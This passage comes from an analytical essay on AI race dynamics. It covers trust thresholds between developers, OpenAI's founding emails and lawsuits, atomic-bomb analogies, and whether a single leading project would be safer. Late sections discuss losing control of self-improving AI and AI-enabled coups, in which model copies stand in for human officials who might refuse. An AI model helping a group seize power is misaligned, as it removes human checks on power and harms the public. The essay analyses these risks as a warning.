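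Suppose that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1. The company should then be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful too is more than 50%. The table shows how that threshold moves when one payoff changes by half a point.

| Condition | Payoff | Starting value | Trust needed if the condition improves | Trust needed if it worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | *a* | 4 | 40% | 67% |
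| Low exposure | *b* | 0 | 33% | 60% |
| Low advantage | *c* | 3 | 40% | 67% |
| Shared downside | *d* | 1 | 33% | 60% |

If *c* were 5, a company would do better by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too, so no amount of trust would be enough to secure cooperation in a single encounter. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats today has to expect retaliation later.

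Openness helps with several of these conditions. A company that shows its rivals how it makes decisions and what precautions it takes gives them grounds to raise *p*. It also gains less from a lapse if they would soon notice it. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies explain their release decisions, let visitors into their laboratories and allow detailed scrutiny of individual systems. They did not want full openness, since some systems are easy to misuse and some data is private. They thought openness worked best when rivals increased it in small steps, so that neither side had much to gain by stopping.

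Distrust can also escalate, because a company that sees another lose trust in it has reason to trust that company less in return. Askell and colleagues noted that some forgiveness is useful, since a misunderstanding could otherwise start a long decline in trust. Secrecy makes misunderstandings more likely. Their analysis assumes that each company understands what the other has done, but they admitted that in practice it may be hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement.

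In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Secrecy makes this promise difficult to carry out, because OpenAI would have to know how close other developers were, and they would have to guess which of them OpenAI considered safety-conscious.

### When a warning looks like a tactic

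Distrust can also stop developers from believing one another's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories that each run a private system for detecting risks. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating to slow it down.

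The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Because each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The second result is that laboratories that disclose evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in any evidence they share. A warning is most credible when a rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

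A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how much suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a training method is dangerous. Its rival tests the method and always issues a warning if the danger is real. If an honest rival would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a warning should raise the company's estimate to 69%. If the company suspects that its rival would issue a warning half the time even without any danger, the same warning raises the estimate only to 18%. If the company would pay for precautions only at an estimate of 30% or more, suspicion would lead it to disregard a warning it would otherwise have acted on, even though the evidence and the danger might be the same.

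Secrecy about internal models makes such suspicion hard to dispel, because rivals cannot repeat the test.

Some people suspected a self-interested motive when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all soon voiced support. A call for restraint can therefore win over rivals who have strong reasons to distrust one another, although endorsing a slowdown in public requires much less sacrifice than being the first to slow down.

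Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything. In the model, a limited disaster makes competitors think the technology is more dangerous, but each still has the same reason to deploy first, and the disaster can even speed them up. The paper predicts that a disaster would slow the race only if it changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

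### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

OpenAI's founding is a good test of the argument, because its founders discussed their motives in private emails. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that became public through Musk's litigation or that OpenAI posted in its own defence. Both sides had an interest in which messages came out, so the collection may omit some that would change the conclusion. But the founders wrote the messages it includes years before the lawsuit.

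In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* notes that fear of Hassabis is a recurring theme in the case documents.

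So people who distrusted the leading developer did start a rival, but DeepMind was not secretive by today's standards. It had described its game-playing systems in *Nature*, and researchers there and elsewhere at Google published a great deal. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In February 2016 he was alarmed by progress he could see, writing that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress".

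OpenAI's founders could learn from DeepMind's papers what its systems did, but not what Hassabis or Google would do with AGI. Bostrom distinguishes openness about science from openness about goals, and DeepMind was much more open about its science. More openness about goals might have calmed the founders somewhat, but they would still have had to believe DeepMind, and they were inclined to suspect its motives. In January 2018 Brockman described the Partnership on AI, a body meant to help companies cooperate on the effects of AI, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

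OpenAI made the competition fiercer from the day it launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer "to try to kill it". The next day, the founders raised salaries by $100,000 and asked staff to promise to ignore any counteroffers.

### The plan to become less open

OpenAI's founders began discussing when to close their research three weeks after the launch. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk, citing a blog post, that making AI open source might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very fast. If safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came nearer. The "open" in the company's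 name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI was partly open about this plan. When a fact-checker for *Wired* asked that March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was best in the short term, but that OpenAI might later hold back a potentially dangerous technology. His draft did not mention the benefit to recruitment. Readers who later saw Sutskever's email could reasonably wonder how much of the early openness had been motivated by principle.

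The exchange also suggests that competition is not the only reason developers become secretive. Sutskever argued for less openness because he was worried about misuse, and he did so before OpenAI had much worth copying. Competition came up later. On 20 July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms for its own results. The next day Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, which might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path from non-profit research to a for-profit company and eventually a government project.

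In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse by continuing to publish if it could not afford to compete with Google. Google, he said, could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Within two years, people in this small circle had added competition to misuse as a reason for sharing less. This is good evidence for the last step in the argument, although Google, the rival they feared most, was older than OpenAI.

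### Distrust among people who shared their secrets

The founders also came to distrust one another. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could easily raise, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, that Musk had sounded almost immovable about holding 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

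Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a 16-member board. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that he would give up control. They told him that although he had said he did not want to control AGI, he had shown in the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. In the same email they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement either, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that two days later Altman told Zilis he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman. Musk stopped the discussions and left the board in February 2018.

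These four people ran the same small organisation and knew its plans, but they distrusted one another over what each would do with power. Inspecting OpenAI's code or accounts could not have settled that. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure in which no one could become a dictator, whatever his intentions. The two also admitted that they had kept their concerns to themselves for fear of losing their partners, and that this had damaged the process.

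### Anthropic and xAI

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because it opposed OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or the sale of AI products as such. He said he was concerned with how to do these things cautiously, honestly and in a way people could trust, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In 2023 he had told *Fortune* that the founders trusted one another and believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this had to go together with work on safety.

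Amodei's account fits the idea that distrust creates rivals, but secrecy had little to do with his distrust, because he had helped run OpenAI's research and knew it firsthand. He also describes a disagreement about strategy and values that better information would not have resolved. Founders have reason to give high-minded reasons for leaving, and the chance to lead their own company may also have mattered. Whatever their motives, the split produced another frontier developer with powerful internal models. Askell, who had written about how companies could come to trust one another, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

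Musk's company xAI seems at first to support the argument better. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source, non-profit counterweight to Google, but that it had become a closed-source company that Microsoft effectively controlled. He started xAI the following month, according to a timeline published by OpenAI. That month he also signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct, and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead.

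OpenAI's secrecy was one of Musk's stated complaints. But he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and in 2017 he had sought majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI. OpenAI maintains that he left because he did not get full control and that he is now using the courts against a competitor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* also accuses him of diverting its researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving software. In his court filing, Musk accuses his co-founders of secretly having other plans and quotes Brockman's private diary from November 2017. Each side claims that the other hid its real aims, and each has a commercial interest in being believed.

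The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all knew more than most outsiders about the organisation they came to distrust, so secrecy about research is unlikely to have been the main cause of any of the three splits. But it may have prolonged the distrust. By 2023 Musk had been off OpenAI's board for five years and the company had stopped publishing the details of its best models, so he had less information about its work than in 2017.

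### The lawsuits

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to the company that he should have known far earlier, as Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The relevant deadlines fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict weakens the claim that concealment explains his late break with OpenAI.

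The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict, and neither ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reported that by mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal because the judge had not yet entered a separate final judgment on these claims. Musk and xAI's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) described the Oakland case as closed in November, which seems true only of the claims that went to the jury.

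Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones. Apple settled in September, and the trial of the claims against OpenAI will begin on 15 March 2027.

In another of the lawsuits, xAI accused OpenAI in 2025 of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It was the second dismissal, and xAI has appealed. The case shows that xAI suspected theft, not that any theft occurred. But a company that expects such accusations, or believes them, has a reason to watch departing staff more closely and to tell the remaining staff less.

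### The fear of a German atomic bomb

The race to build the atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. American and British scientists knew little about the German programme during the war and planned for the worst. The German authorities had decided in 1942 against a full-scale attempt because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Allied investigators found proof of this in captured papers in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was not on course to build a bomb, but the project went on.

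Secrecy also revealed the American nuclear effort. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A frontier AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may likewise show its rivals which research to pursue.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr feared that keeping the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union, then an ally, would lead to an arms race after the war. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, without revealing how to make one, and to propose international control. They refused, and agreed to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in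 1949, and in 1950 Bohr appealed to the United Nations for an "open world" in which states could see what others were doing.

Bohr reasoned, much as Askell and colleagues do, that states have more reason to cooperate if they learn of a dangerous project from its owner than if they learn of it from spies. Nobody can tell whether he was right about Stalin, who might have taken the information and built the bomb anyway.

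The German case is a poor guide to AI companies. Secrecy misled the Allies about how much progress Germany had made, but they were right about its hostility, and no disclosure between countries at war would have reassured them. The American project also could not split as OpenAI did, because a physicist who distrusted its leaders could resign but could not raise money from investors to start a rival bomb project. AI companies in one country are subject to the same laws, and their researchers change employers and talk to one another, so rivals can build trust in ways that wartime governments could not. But a rival can copy an AI method much faster than a state can build a uranium enrichment plant, so an AI company risks more by being open about its methods.

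### Simulated races

There have been few races of this kind, so some researchers have used games to study them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

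Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it, through a public-private partnership or by taking over the companies. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. They generally split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

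All this is consistent with the argument that hidden plans and unverifiable promises cause distrust, but it is weak evidence for it. The designers built the game around a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may have produced a dangerous race because they expected one. Players could also break agreements without risking the lost customers or lawsuits that a real chief executive might face. The facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching between the roles of a Democratic and a Republican president, which casts doubt on how well players can imitate a foreign government or a rival company.

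The findings also come from the recollections of people who helped run the game, who may remember betrayals better than quiet cooperation. Most importantly, the study does not compare these games with ones in which players could see one another's work, so it is unclear whether the players distrusted one another because of secrecy or because only a few of them could win.

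## Whether a single leading project would end the race

If distrust keeps producing new competitors, one answer is to leave only one project able to build the most advanced AI. A project with a secure lead could take precautions without needing its competitors' trust. It could stop for months to test a system without fearing that a rival would overtake it, and it could give safety research the money and computing power that a company in a close race would put into speed. With a large enough lead, it might also keep others from launching reckless systems, or use its own AI to strengthen the world's defences before those systems were launched.

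A single leading project could be safer than many projects even if it is no more careful than each of them. Suppose each of *n* projects independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that none does is 0.9^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

| Projects | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance each would need for the total to be 10% |
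|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |

Ten projects would be as safe as a single one only if each were about ten times as careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. When several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

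Real projects, however, are not independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one went ahead recklessly would be closer to 10% than to 65%. A project's caution may also depend on how it came to be alone. A single project with a 41% chance of going ahead recklessly is as dangerous as five independent projects with a 10% chance each.

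### Four routes to one project

If AI takes over most AI research, each model would help build the next, and one company's small lead might grow until nobody could close it. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a national AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, under extreme vetting, constant monitoring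 and limits on their freedom to leave. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Developers could also join forces by agreement, as OpenAI promised to do in its Charter, or several governments could found an international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty. Forethought has discussed Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries once shared a satellite network, as one model. A project on this model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon. Rendall and colleagues warn that an international monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles as the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy.

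| Route | What the project must keep secret | What secrecy it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| One company pulls ahead | Methods and weights, from every rival | None |
| National project | Methods, weights and sites, from other states | Among the companies that merge |
| Voluntary merger | Methods and weights, from everyone outside it | Among the partners, even before they merge |
| International project | Weights, from non-members and criminals | Among the member states |

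A national project in the United States would end much of the secrecy between American companies but increase secrecy between the United States and China. An international project could reduce secrecy between the two countries, but only if both joined. If China stayed out, it would have much the same reasons to fear an American-led coalition as an American project.

### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

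In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that developers close to AGI would compete too hard to take adequate precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited the clause in its post *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

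If one of five projects stepped aside in this way, the chance of a reckless launch in the example above would fall from 41% to 34%, and the leader would gain help as well as time. But the clause applies only if the other project gets close first, so two companies that each believed they were ahead could both make this promise and keep racing. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. If other developers also published less, it would be harder to tell when a project was close enough for the clause to apply.

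The clause may no longer reflect OpenAI's policy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June, two months later, and Altman's text does not withdraw it. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is weaker because it does not specify when it would apply or require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman has also opposed having a single winner. On his blog, which Euronews quoted, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was "for no one to have the ring".

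### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expected that merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, by giving companies reason to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

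Hadshar and Davidson were less sure how a merger would affect the race with China. If Western developers pooled their chips, they could move faster and build a longer lead. That lead could give them time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be especially valuable. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause before superintelligence.

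The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much these reactions matter. With five Western projects and one Chinese project, each with a 10% chance of going ahead recklessly, the total risk is 47%. Merging the Western five cuts it to 19%. But if the merger alarmed China and the two remaining projects hurried until each had a 27% chance, the total would be back at 47%. The merger therefore lowers the total risk only if the reaction is weaker than this.

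The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and closer help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought a merger was more likely to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China. They also thought the government could provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

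Their best guess was that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stressed how uncertain they were. They might be wrong if only a single project could be secure, if regulation failed to restrain separate companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so a reader who thinks it is much higher has more reason to accept a monopoly that reduces it.

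Hadshar and Davidson disputed the view that a single project is inevitable, which leads some people to favour shaping one early. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the revenue and both profit. Antitrust law also works against monopolies. A government could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

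Hadshar and Davidson suggested a compromise in which a central project would do only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train ever larger models but preserve competition for customers. They thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement, a single project or several, mattered more than the number of projects.

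### A leader that cannot see its rivals

A lead gives a project time for safety work only if the project knows how long the lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but cannot easily count AI, and that tests of AI ability are imprecise and often misleading. Two states could both conclude they were ahead, or both fear they were behind.

Hidden internal models make the problem worse. Suppose a leader's best model is ten months ahead of a rival's best public one. The rival also has an internal model that is anywhere from zero to eight months ahead of its public one, with every value equally likely. The leader's true lead is then between two and ten months. If it pauses for four months, it has a 75% chance of staying ahead. With three such rivals, independent of one another, the chance of staying ahead of all of them falls to 42%. If the rivals disclosed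 what their internal models could do, the leader would know whether it could pause without losing its lead.

A secretive bid for dominance also gives rivals a reason to hide more of their own work, which makes the leader less certain how far ahead it is when it most needs to know. Even a leader that knows it is ahead may not slow down. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

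### How rivals might respond

Rivals who see one state trying to dominate AI have reasons to stop it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two premises behind such a bid: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. They argue that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, because superintelligence might let the United States destroy their nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

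A leading project is at risk whether or not it can keep its work secret. If spies can steal the work, rivals keep up and the lead disappears. If they cannot, rivals may attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it succeeds. Moving the work to one guarded site would slow down spies but give an attacker a single target.

Katzke and Futerman considered three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to beat them. The state might hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal a project of this size. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

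Rendall and colleagues were less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But they thought that if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which states would disable any project that tried to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, thought this might buy time but could not stop better algorithms and chips from eventually making large data centres unnecessary. Secrecy would also make this kind of deterrence more dangerous, because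 a state might fire missiles at a data centre if it wrongly believed that a rival was training a powerful system there.

### Whether a decisive lead could be safe

Even without sabotage, a project might not get far enough ahead to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagined AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Followers can also use theft or distillation to catch up with fewer resources than leaders need to advance.

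A decisive lead is easier to imagine if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. But Katzke and Futerman observed that people would then have the least time to develop new controls, and that existing controls might not work on a far more capable system. A state that lost control of its AI would gain no advantage from being first. This is a serious problem for the single-leader argument, because the conditions most likely to produce a secure lead would also make that lead hard to use safely.

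The race to get ahead also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. The leading project could recover that time by stopping development later. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these tests are of little use if the project will not stop when they find it.

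### How much trust restraint requires

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice facing two states as a game. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then change them one argument at a time. The table adds Katzke and Futerman's payoffs and the level of trust needed, which is how likely a state must think the other is to hold back before it should hold back too.

| Version | Payoff if both hold back | If it races alone | If it holds back alone | If both race | Trust needed |
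|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the percentages are illustrations. Trust can secure restraint only if a state prefers restraint by both sides to racing alone, as in Askell and colleagues' analysis of companies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if states do have that preference, even imperfect ways of checking on a rival could provide enough trust.

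Their conclusion depends on governments agreeing that victory would be so dangerous. A government that expects to win and stay in control will most prefer to be the only one racing. Katzke and Futerman gave the example of a state that might build superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control of it. The state thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the state holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, so building looks like the smaller risk. Good evidence about the Chinese programme could reverse the choice by lowering the state's estimate from 20% to below 10%.

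Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They thought such certainty unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they argued that no race between states to build AGI was yet under way. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China was still not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme, however, might produce the same public evidence.

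### The case for keeping a lead over authoritarian states

Aschenbrenner wrote before these three critiques appeared, but his essays contain answers to several of their points. He expected that without a national project, private companies would keep racing rather than show restraint, and that their security would be so poor that China could steal their work. Everyone's safety would then depend on China's precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the American firm Gladstone AI, also says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the country, though it warns that a national project would be hard to secure too.

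In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States the margin to get safety right. The government project he proposed would "spend some of our lead" on unsolved safety problems, which competing companies could do only if they all agreed. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because some safety measurements looked ambiguous, amid intelligence reports that China had stolen the weights. He thought regulation would be too slow for such decisions. He wasn't confident that a government would make them well, but he preferred it to start-ups.

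His other answer, in *The Free World Must Prevail* from Situational Awareness, is that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race. Someone who shares that view will consider it a disaster to hold back alone, so they will want more than an 11% chance that China is holding back too before doing so. Aschenbrenner did want international limits on superintelligence eventually, but only after the United States had secured its lead and could negotiate or enforce them from a position of strength.

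Rendall and colleagues replied that this plan assumes that China would let the United States get there without going to war, and that Washington could then intimidate or defeat Beijing at an acceptable cost. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They saw little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach found that Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were mostly unfulfilled or reversed, while his forecasts about computing and energy held up better. But the years in which Aschenbrenner expected the national project to begin have not yet passed.

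His argument for better security is stronger than his argument for going faster. A company that prevents theft keeps more of its lead without speeding up, and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma still applies if security becomes so strong that a rival state sees force as its only option, but protecting models against theft does not commit a country to a race for superintelligence.

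### Fewer people to catch a mistake

A merger would also remove people who might notice the leader about to make a mistake. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that competitors have both the technical expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. If one outside group has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in the leader's safety plan, the chance that at least one of five such groups will spot it is 83%, provided they work independently.

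Independent experts can check a project's plan only if they can see it. Five companies that hide their work from one another run the risks of a race and get few of the benefits of mutual scrutiny. A single project that let many independent experts examine its work might be better checked than all five. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from government control of AGI development and proposes seven features to make it safer. But the project Aschenbrenner described would share its plans with only a few hundred vetted people, so Kokotajlo's objection to secret development would apply to it.

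## The danger of one group controlling advanced AI

Even if those few hundred people made no mistakes and the AI worked as intended, whoever gave them their orders could use the finished system to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that in the extreme, one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all global power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone is not a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it would lead to one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

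### Why rulers have needed other people

One explanation of this danger starts from the fact that nobody has ever ruled alone. A dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to pass them on and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, warn others or do the job badly, so anyone planning a coup has to worry about who will refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work, however. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army cleared the streets without him.

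In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer need people's consent. They think a very small group, or even one person, could then carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

Replacing officials with AI could also make a plot more likely to succeed. If a plot needs 20 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 go along is only 12%. Suppose the plotter replaces them with 20 copies of one model, and there is a 10% chance that its training makes it refuse. The copies will probably all behave alike, so the plot has a 90% chance of going ahead. Much therefore depends on who decides how the model behaves. If developers trained it to refuse reliably, the same uniformity could protect the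 public, because no copy would give in to threats or bribes.

Economic growth could concentrate power without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path. If one country is a year ahead of another, its economy is about 4% larger when economies on that path double every 20 years, twice as large when they double every year, and 16 times as large when they double every three months. The leader could then use its temporary advantage to claim unexploited resources and make its lead permanent.

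### How a small group could take power

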